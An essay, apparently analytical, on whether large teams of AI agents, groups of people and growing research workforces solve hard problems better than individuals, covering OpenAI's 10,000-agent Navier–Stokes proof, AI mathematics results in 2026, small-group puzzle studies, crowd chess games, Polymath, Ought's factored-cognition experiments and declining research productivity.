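Many mathematical questions have no obvious score. AlphaEvolve can find an example that improves a bound, but it usually can't prove that no better example exists. Georgiev and colleagues judged it good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. Stronger models have since answered some questions that have no obvious score. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from OpenAI's Astra model, including the existence of non-sofic groups. Whether such groups exist was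 a long-standing yes-or-no question in algebra, with no partial score for a search to improve.

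## Teams of AI agents on open mathematical problems

Searches like AlphaEvolve's need a score to measure progress, but a half-finished proof rarely has one. A team of AI agents can work without a score because each agent can read the others' partial arguments and decide which to continue. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents this way to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

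The problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". A real fluid can't do this, so a blowup would mean that the equations had stopped describing it. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and accepts a proof of any of four statements. Statements A and B are that the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D are that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. (A and C are about a fluid that fills infinite space, B and D about one whose motion repeats periodically in space.)

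### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

The account in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) begins with a new model, which the company had been training since August 28. On September 1, its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones and a few others. The effort then went through five stages:

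1. The researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could send each other messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups had to prove that the fluid's motion stays smooth, and others that it can break down.
2. They also tried easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that a blowup can happen with no outside force.
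3. The researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
4. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

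The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at the same time. It proved statements C and D on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours rewriting the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI executives told Axios that solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars" (*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million, although the internal model may cost more or less to run.

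The 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. They sent 2.7 million messages about the problem, or about 270 each, so the average agent wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent. They evidently did most of their thinking alone. A single agent writing 50 tokens per second would take 82 years to write as much, though it might not need to, since many of the agents were probably repeating each other's work.

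### What the run shows about numbers

A very large team of agents running a very strong model can solve a Millennium problem in four days. We can't tell from this run whether a smaller team would have failed, because OpenAI reported no smaller run on the same problem. Suppose, to simplify, that the agents had worked independently. One success is consistent with each agent having either a one-in-10,000 or a one-in-100 chance of finding the proof. With the lower chance, 10,000 agents would succeed 63% of the time and 100 agents only 1% of the time. With the higher chance, 100 agents would already succeed 63% of the time.

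The model was also new, and OpenAI describes it as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its strongest model until then. According to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that an earlier attempt at the Millennium problems with Astra had failed. The September effort had both a better model and an enormous amount of compute, so its success can't be credited to either one alone. The upgrade during the run makes it even harder to separate their effects, because the agents that finished the proof were better than the ones that started it.

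People contributed too, mainly by judging where to put the effort. They noticed that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes more promising and moved the agents to that problem. The Euler solution may have helped the agents much as short sketches of the right idea helped stuck models in Hasan and colleagues' olympiad experiments. However, the agents had found that solution themselves, and OpenAI says its later prompts also drew on the agents' own intermediate results.

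The rumour influenced that choice because several million dollars is better spent on a problem that somebody else seems to have solved than on one that may be out of reach. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it by having agents search the software.

Credit for the work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI models on related problems for almost a year. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting their method after hearing of their progress. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the company. He said its model solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof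 follows a method similar to theirs.

Buckmaster had put his drafts into Codex, and Willison quotes him saying he got no answer when he asked again about training. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

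The basic approach came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

### Mathematicians working with models

Alpöge and Buckmaster released their first results just before OpenAI announced its own. They proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Earlier work on similar equations had needed a rougher force. According to Willison, they had used Claude and Codex extensively, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, before their breakthrough on August 15. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes the approach they adopted from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. It starts with one flow and repeatedly adds small, localized ripples of high frequency. The existing flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, until the ripple dominates just before the blowup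 and the next round can begin.

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that in November the pair went further than OpenAI's September result by proving, with heavy use of AI, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they also wrote a human-readable proof of the unforced Euler result, which OpenAI's agents had reached in September. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions.

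The unforced blowup is the stronger theorem, and two mathematicians working with AI models proved it without OpenAI's team of 10,000 agents. But they had two more months, newer models and a published proof of the forced case, so the comparison doesn't show that expert guidance can replace a given number of agents. Estimating that number would require token counts for both approaches, starting from the same knowledge. The new theorem also shows that the agents OpenAI had told to prove permanent smoothness were trying to prove something false, so no number of them could have succeeded. By dividing the agents among the possible answers, OpenAI avoided assigning all of them to the wrong one.

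*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Alpöge also proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, working with internal Claude models. The hypothesis says where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from the zeros at the negative even integers, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis puts every one of them on the strip's centre line.

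Seven weeks earlier, an OpenAI model had ruled out an eighth of the strip on each side, in a 199-page paper. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, and infer that it took far more compute than the company's other results from that period. They quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called it a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

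On the minimum-spanning-tree problem, people did much less of the thinking. The task is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the number of possible links. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the model GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them.

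### One prompt and three hours

Most of the year's results came from much smaller runs. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and its announcement links the model that produced them to the Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

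The Navier–Stokes run therefore used between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result. Its agents wrote an average of 13 million tokens each, about as many as one of those results took in total. In token count, the run was like making 10,000 of the October attempts on one problem and letting the agents message each other.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the October figures also show how often such attempts succeed. The 372 results fully solve 63% of the problems they address, or about 234, and solve special cases of another 27%. (By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.) The model therefore fully solved about one problem in 17. If the failures took as much compute as the successes, each full solution took about 51 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, or $1,700 to $17,000 at the estimated prices. That is still hundreds of times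 less than the Navier–Stokes run.

Some of the October results also built on each other. One proof shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two other new results in the release. Four other papers cite the result about the zeta function. So agents can share work through finished papers without exchanging messages while they think.

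Ten earlier results, which OpenAI published on August 1, cost even less. They came from a pre-release version of Astra, and OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total (quoted in the commentator Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) took the figure to be for each problem, and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Even on his reading, the ten solutions would cost about $20,000, less than a hundredth of the cost of the Navier–Stokes tokens at public prices.

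### A better idea in place of exponential search

A result from October shows most clearly how much computation a better idea can save. In the logic problem 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The best earlier methods needed roughly 1.31^n, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, some exponential growth of this kind was unavoidable.

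The hypothesis turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose number of steps is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, in a proof the company released on October 26.

The table shows how many variables each kind of method could handle with a given number of steps. The last row uses √n as an example of a power that grows more slowly than n, but the new method's actual growth may differ.

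| Steps needed for n variables | Variables within reach of 2^60 steps | Variables within reach of 2^70 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n (try everything) | 60 | 70 |
| 1.31^n (best earlier methods) | 154 | 180 |
| 2^√n (illustration) | 3,600 | 4,900 |

About a thousand times as much computing would let the first method handle ten more variables, the second 26 more and the third 1,300 more. In this illustration, no realistic number of extra computers would let the older methods catch up. But the theorem is about how fast the computing needed grows as problems get larger, so an older method may still be faster on problems of practical size.

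The model had to find the idea only once, and anyone can now use it. A solver that would need an impossible amount of search to make up for its limited ability can instead spend a feasible amount of thought looking for a better method. Whether it finds one depends on its ability and on whether a better method exists.

### New models or larger runs

djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to early December, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

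Such counts can mislead, because a problem's status can change without new mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier and nobody had updated the list. Outdated entries are less likely to distort a count of the most-discussed problems, whose status many mathematicians follow.

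djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release had a similar share, at 78 of 372. Most of the results prove or disprove a general statement by argument, which requires ideas that fit together over many pages. If most had been counterexamples, they would have looked like the work of large-scale search, since a machine can try a great many candidates and can often check a counterexample quickly.

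The order of events can help to separate the effect of new models from that of larger runs.

| When (2026) | Model | Size of the effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think | Simple prompts in web apps | Little promise on 14 open problems |
| August | Pre-release Astra | About $2,000 of tokens in total | Ten open problems solved |
| September | Stronger internal model | About 100 agents, then about 10,000 | Euler and Navier–Stokes blowups |
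| October | Internal model linked to the September proof | Mostly one agent, about three hours of Pro compute on average | Results on 372 of about 4,000 problems |

The first and last rows both describe small efforts with very different outcomes. Better models are the most natural explanation. In the first row, Epoch AI found that the models could usually solve easier variants with known answers. On the open problems, they sometimes tried numerical optimization where a conceptual approach was probably necessary, or recognized the problem as open and gave up. More thinking time would help little with either failure unless it also led the model to change its approach. Even so, Epoch AI expected more thinking to be an important ingredient.

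The contrast is weaker than it looks because it rests on only 14 problems. If these were as hard as the October problems, a model that fully solved one problem in 17, as in October, would still fail on all 14 about 43% of the time. The web-app prompts also weren't matched in compute to the October runs. A clean test would give an early-2026 model three hours of Pro compute on each of the 4,000 October problems.

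Models from two companies refuted the same long-standing hypothesis about 3-SAT, and both proofs became public in October. This, too, is easier to explain if both companies' models had recently become good enough than if the refutation took one unusually large run.

Larger runs seem to have mattered most for the hardest problems. The Navier–Stokes proof took a huge team of agents, and the zeta-function result apparently took much more than the standard three hours. Most likely, new models brought hundreds of problems within reach of a small run, and much larger runs added a few more. How much the larger runs helped is unknown, because nobody has published success rates for one, 100 and 10,000 agents on the same set of open problems.

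### One agent or several on the same budget

Controlled comparisons exist for easier tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team: one whose members worked independently, one with a coordinator that assigned and checked the work (centralized), one whose members discussed the work with each other (decentralized), and one that combined coordination and discussion. The study tested 180 combinations of model, team and task, with models from three families, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets.

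On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. An analyst's question often splits into parts, such as revenue, costs and competitors, which different agents can research separately. On web research, decentralized teams gained 9.2% and centralized ones only 0.2%. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Making an object in the game takes a series of steps, and each step changes the materials available for the next.

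A team of agents can do worse than a single agent because each member gets only part of the budget. If five agents share one budget and spend a third of it on messages, each has about 13% of the budget for its own work. That may be enough for a fifth of a financial report, but not for an indivisible chain of reasoning that takes half the budget. Splitting the budget can hurt even without messages. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

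Errors also spread through teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent, and centralized teams by only 4.4, because the coordinator could catch some mistakes before they reached the final answer. A Lean check catches mistakes in a finished proof more reliably, but a team cannot use it to decide which unfinished idea to pursue.

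Agents use tokens to read messages as well as to write them, and the total grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of the 2.7 million messages in the Navier–Stokes run had contained 500 tokens and gone to all 10,000 agents, every agent would have had to read 1.35 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as it wrote. A team that large can work only if most messages go to few members or someone condenses them, as the researchers did with Codex.

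Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. A single agent almost never solves a famous open problem, so by that measure a team has plenty of room to help. But their tasks were far shorter than a research problem, and the budget was fixed, so each team member had to think less than a lone agent would. The Navier–Stokes agents had 13 million tokens each, so working in a team didn't leave them short of tokens for thinking. For a laboratory with that much compute, the relevant comparison is between 10,000 agents that share their findings and 10,000 that don't.

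## Groups and crowds of people working on one problem

Psychologists have long compared people who work on a problem together with the same number who work on it separately, a comparison that is missing for OpenAI's agents. In 1932, Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Two were river crossings, one with jealous husbands and their wives and one with missionaries and cannibals. The third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 tries and the individuals in 5 of 63. Shaw attributed the groups' higher success rate to their discussions.

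In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) showed that the number of people alone could explain much of the difference between groups and individuals. In their simplest model, a group solves a puzzle if at least one member could have solved it alone. If each person has a chance p of solving it, a group of k people succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the coverage formula with people in place of attempts.

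| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Model's prediction for groups of four | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

In the first row, each person has a one-in-seven chance of solving the problem, so all four members of a group would fail (6/7)^4 of the time, or 54%. The model therefore predicts that 46% of groups succeed, and the actual result of three in five is well within chance variation. Groups clearly did better than the model predicted only on the missionaries puzzle, and the prediction of zero there is uncertain. If one student in ten could solve it, all 21 students would still fail 11% of the time, and the model would predict a 34% success rate for groups.

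### Why real groups miss the prediction

Groups often do worse than the model predicts. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called the shortfall *process loss* in 1972 and traced it to poor coordination and weak motivation. Members wait for their turn to speak, repeat each other's work or leave the effort to someone else. A group may also hear the right answer and reject it. For example, a group of four might accept an answer only when at least two members have found it independently. If each member has a one-in-seven chance of finding it, the group succeeds 10% of the time, less often than one person working alone.

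Groups can also do better than the model predicts by combining partial solutions. Lorge and Solomon's second model divides a puzzle into two stages. Suppose 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. A random group of four then has a 61% chance of being able to do both stages. This includes a 13% chance that the group can solve the puzzle together although no member could solve it alone. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to fit Shaw's results, so the match with the three successes in five isn't independent evidence for their second model.

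The advantage of pooling grows with the number of steps in a problem. If a problem has ten steps and each person has a 50% chance of getting each one right, at least one of four people working separately will solve it about 0.4% of the time. If the four work together and adopt the right step whenever anyone proposes it, they get each step right 94% of the time and solve the whole problem 52% of the time. Pooling has the same effect here as a checker for every step, and it depends on the group recognizing the right step.

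### Letters, numbers and groups of three

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) tested groups on a puzzle whose right answer the members can recognize. Ten letters stand for the ten digits in an unknown order, and the solvers try to work out the full code in as few trials as possible. On each trial, they propose a sum in letters and receive the answer in letters. They then guess what one letter stands for and learn whether they are right. A clever first move is to add all ten letters, because the total must be 45 and so the two letters of the answer stand for 4 and 5.

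In the study, 760 students worked alone or in groups of two to five. The researchers compared each group with the best of an equal number of individuals, a much harder standard than the average individual. Groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best individual they were compared with. Pairs did no better than two separate people, according to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) also found that groups of three beat pairs and the best individuals on a similar task.

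Groups of four and five did not differ measurably from groups of three, even though the best of five people working separately should be somewhat better than the best of three. Perhaps the fourth and fifth members mostly proposed ideas that someone else in the group already had. The puzzle also limits the gain, because identifying ten letters takes a certain minimum of information. The result therefore doesn't establish three as the best size for longer problems, and the researchers called for tests on other tasks.

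The study counted trials, not hours of work. In an hour of discussion, a group of three uses three person-hours and a group of five uses five. On this puzzle, the two extra people added person-hours without improving the result.

ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* quotes Laughlin's explanation that the members together produced and adopted correct answers, rejected wrong ones and processed information effectively. In 1986, he and Alan Ellis wrote that an answer is *demonstrable* when the members share a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information. Whoever has the answer must also be able and willing to explain it, and the others must know enough to follow. Under these conditions, one member who is right can convince four who are wrong, but on a question of taste or a forecast, the others may outvote that member.

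In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an earlier study Laughlin worked on, participants had to infer a hidden rule from examples. A single counterexample proves a rule wrong, but no number of fitting examples proves it right. In the first experiment, groups of four matched the best of four individuals at rejecting wrong rules, but only the second-best at finding the correct one. Groups with more time and a different set of evidence matched the best individual at both.

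### Two world champions against the crowd

Two games come close to the contest between a thousand average players and one master. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played one of them against anyone who wanted to vote on the internet. He made a move every second day, and the voters had 24 hours to choose a reply. The most popular move was played. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. After four months and 62 moves, 51% of the voters chose to resign.

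The World held out that long with a lot of expert help. Microsoft appointed four strong teenage players to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old US women's champion Irina Krush, also read the public forum, corresponded with grandmasters and kept a shared tree of moves and replies. Michael Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, reports that the World played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. He thinks her coordination let the team use many people's ideas and play far better than anyone could have expected from the individual players. He points out that the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that lacked this kind of coordination.

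A tournament player who read Nielsen's essay disagreed. He argued that the game was really between Kasparov and a few experts, whose advice the crowd followed. Weak voters did little harm because their bad moves were scattered. If half the voters choose at random among 30 moves and the other half split evenly between two good ones, each bad move gets under 2% of the vote and each good one about 27%. In the actual game, 2.4% of the votes on one move were for illegal moves. The reader put Krush 300 to 400 rating points below Kasparov. At that gap, the weaker player scores 9–15% on average, but the reader thought a day per move would greatly reduce Kasparov's advantage.

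The result fits both accounts. Telling them apart would have required a game between Kasparov and the same four coaches without the crowd. Both sides also used chess programs, which makes the result harder to interpret, and Nielsen reports that Kasparov thought the World probably relied on them too much at one point. Kasparov could also read the World's public discussions.

In 2025, Magnus Carlsen played a similar game on Chess.com under Freestyle rules, which make memorized openings useless by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns. *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match* predicted that he would win "by a wide margin". TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game ended in a draw after 32 moves and six weeks. The World's 143,000 players cast 508,000 votes, so the average player voted on fewer than four moves.

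The crowd nearly lost on its fifth move. *Magnus Vs. The World Update* describes how a bishop move that would have lost a piece led the early voting until the team's discussion turned enough people against it. The move still got 35% of the vote and lost by only 700 votes. Many players made the same attractive mistake, so the bad votes did not scatter this time. An argument that showed why the move loses helped the crowd avoid it. Condorcet's theorem implies that more voters with the same habits would not have helped.

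The World again had coaches, five of them, including a grandmaster who had recently finished ahead of Carlsen in an online tournament. A player rated 200 points below Carlsen would score 24% against him on average, which could mean drawing almost half the games and losing the rest. A single good coach might therefore have drawn this game alone. Anyone with a phone can also consult a program far stronger than Carlsen. Chess.com's rules forbid this, but the site can't watch 143,000 people, and a few of the program's moves posted in the discussion could have influenced the vote.

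The crowds' record against champions is also less impressive than one draw suggests. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014. Including the Karpov and Kasparov games, the crowds have four losses and one draw. Crowds of ordinary players can evidently reach a high level if strong players guide them, but none of these games measures how much the ordinary players added.

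### Polymath

In early 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried open collaboration on a research problem by inviting readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, which concerns noughts and crosses in many dimensions, a player who fills any fixed share of the cells, however small, must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions. A proof already existed, but it used advanced tools from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

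The participants posted partial ideas immediately so that others could correct or extend them. After 37 days and about 800 comments, Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded, and the proof turned out to be correct. Anyone could join, but only 27 people contributed to the mathematics. They included Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, so the project showed what a small number of excellent mathematicians can do in public.

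Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur analysed the comments in 2011 and found that a small percentage of participants wrote most of the material, but almost everyone contributed something that influenced the work. Counting comments would therefore understate what occasional contributors added.

A later Polymath project improved a result about prime numbers. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. The group worked through his argument and tightened each part, which reduced the bound to 4,680. Then James Maynard, working alone, found a different and simpler method that gave 600, and the group used it to reach 246. The problem suited a group because it came in separate parts and everyone could see whether the number had fallen. But the proof that started the project and the new method that took it below 4,680 both came from individuals. (Tao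 found much the same method independently.)

Other group projects did not solve their problems. One, on the Erdős discrepancy problem, stalled around 2012. The question is whether, in any infinite sequence of +1s and −1s, one can reach a total as far from zero as one likes by choosing a whole number d and adding the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, up to some point. Tao proved in 2015 that one can, after a reader of his blog suggested that his current work might be relevant. He used a simplification from the Polymath project, but the proof also needed a recent theorem by two other mathematicians, which did not exist when the project stopped. Another project looked for a fast method of finding large primes without random choices, and produced only partial results.

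### Can ten-minute thinkers add up to an expert?

In these projects, contributors could spend weeks learning the problem. The *factored cognition* hypothesis is that people who each work for only a few minutes can together solve hard problems by dividing them into small, self-contained questions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building capable AI systems this way, by combining many copies of a model that imitates a person working for a short time. Developers can collect far more records of people thinking for ten minutes than for ten years. Ought, a research non-profit, tested the hypothesis on people.

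Buck Shlegeris (2017) suggested a game called relay programming, in which each player works on a problem for ten minutes, then hands it to someone who has never seen it. He picked a mathematical programming puzzle that he was 75% confident he would solve in five hours but expected to make little progress on in ten minutes. Ought ran the game in late 2018, and Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe the results in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. The players passed on a shared notes document and a code editor, and a website checked the answers automatically.

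Working in relay, the 103 volunteers started 40 problems that would each have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. They spent 48 hours in total and solved four, or one every 12 hours. The average was 72 minutes per problem, but the time was divided very unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. On the longest chain, 41 players in a row failed to find a mistake in a single line of code. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay is probably less efficient than working alone, at least for inexperienced players, but they made no rigorous comparison.

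One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and using all ten minutes to read them. If catching up takes r of the ten minutes, each minute of new work takes 10/(10 − r) minutes of labour, which is 3.3 minutes if r is seven and ten if r is nine. If r is ten, the relay makes no progress, however many people join. The same player made the most progress when an earlier one had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because that didn't require understanding the whole problem.

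Ought then tried dividing up the work of evaluating an argument, which seemed easier than dividing up the work of finding one. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed valid. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments.

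| What the judges evaluated | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 9 of 24 | 2 of 25 |
| A two-level argument, one step per judge | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

These figures are optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. A more ordinary rule gave 59% for the two-level arguments. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and Ought could not tell whether the second level helped. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), called the results not very conclusive.

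Some of the errors occurred because the information was hard to divide. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations from a review of it called them "rich kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was spread throughout, so no short quotation refuted the claim.

Critics think that much expert thinking is hard to divide in this way. An engineer may see that the best fix for a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, but only if she understands both lasers and algorithms. A concept can be equally hard to divide. Workers who know arithmetic and have one day each could learn some algebra in that time. According to the critics, no number of them would invent a method that depends on calculus, because none would have the concepts to see what was needed. Like the clerk with pencil and paper, they could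 carry out the steps of a program that invents the method, but somebody would have to supply the program.

Christiano replies that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and that experiments should settle the disagreement. Supporters add that the workers need not divide the problem well at first, because they can start by asking how to approach it and give that question its own tree of helpers. The workers can also write out a concept as a large set of linked statements, so that each of them handles only a few. On this view, Ought's failures are weak evidence because the trees were tiny.

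Testing much larger trees with people is impractical. If every worker asks two further questions, a tree with 20 levels below the first worker needs about two million people. At ten minutes each, their work would add up to 175 years of full-time work for one person.

Language models can do the work in such a tree far more cheaply than people can. The research group EleutherAI had a model solve nested arithmetic expressions in separate steps, and found that it made more mistakes on more deeply nested expressions because every step has to be right. Checking the steps would help with arithmetic, but it would not supply a concept that none of the workers has.

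## Research organizations and the output of science

Firms and governments have been adding researchers for decades, which tests the value of adding people on a far larger scale than puzzle groups or chess crowds can. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured researchers' productivity in areas where progress is easy to count, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip. They divided the yearly percentage improvement by the number of researchers, which they estimated by dividing research spending by skilled workers' wages. Money spent on equipment therefore counts as extra researchers.

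The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, the number of researchers needed rose by an average of 15% per doubling. Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) estimates that chip researchers' productivity fell 7% a year, which halves it every ten years.

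In farming, too, corn and soybean yields kept growing at a similar rate while the research effort behind them grew at least sixfold, according to the newsletter What's New Under the Sun. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs per year did not quite double. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s without a lasting increase in productivity growth.

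These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. The first doublings added a few thousand transistors to a chip and recent ones added billions, so a researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did. Percentages make sense for living standards, but they mean that researchers have to achieve more and more to keep the measured rate of progress constant.

### Crowding, harder ideas and less able researchers

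Chip firms' research effort has risen eighteenfold since 1971, but progress has not sped up. The problems may have become 18 times as hard, with the extra researchers dividing the work perfectly, or the problems may be no harder, with the extra researchers mostly repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If the firms went back to their 1971 staffing, progress would fall to an eighteenth of its current speed in the first case and barely slow in the second. Both effects may also be present. For example, if 18 times as many researchers together get work done 4.2 times as fast (the square root of 18), the problems have become 4.2 times as hard.

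The historical trend fits all of these possibilities, because the number of researchers and the difficulty of the problems rose together. The difference matters a lot for AI, because a company that suddenly runs a million copies of a model faces the crowding immediately, while the problems get harder only as the copies make progress.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) explains why crowding affects research more than ordinary production. A second robot factory can make as many robots as the first, but a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods that make this possible *parallelization technology*. He suggests measuring crowding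 separately by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time.

Some of the decline may have a third cause, a fall in the average ability of researchers. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the share of workers in research tripled. They infer this mainly from earnings. Researchers who move to other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. If the average ability of chip researchers had also halved, 18 times as many people would have supplied only nine times as much ability. Earnings are an indirect measure of research ability, but they also cite a Danish study in which the average IQ of new PhD students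 fell substantially after the country expanded enrolment.

### Why adding people can delay a project

Within a single project, extra people also have to learn the work and coordinate with each other. Frederick Brooks managed IBM's OS/360 operating system, and from that experience he formulated what he called Brooks's law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

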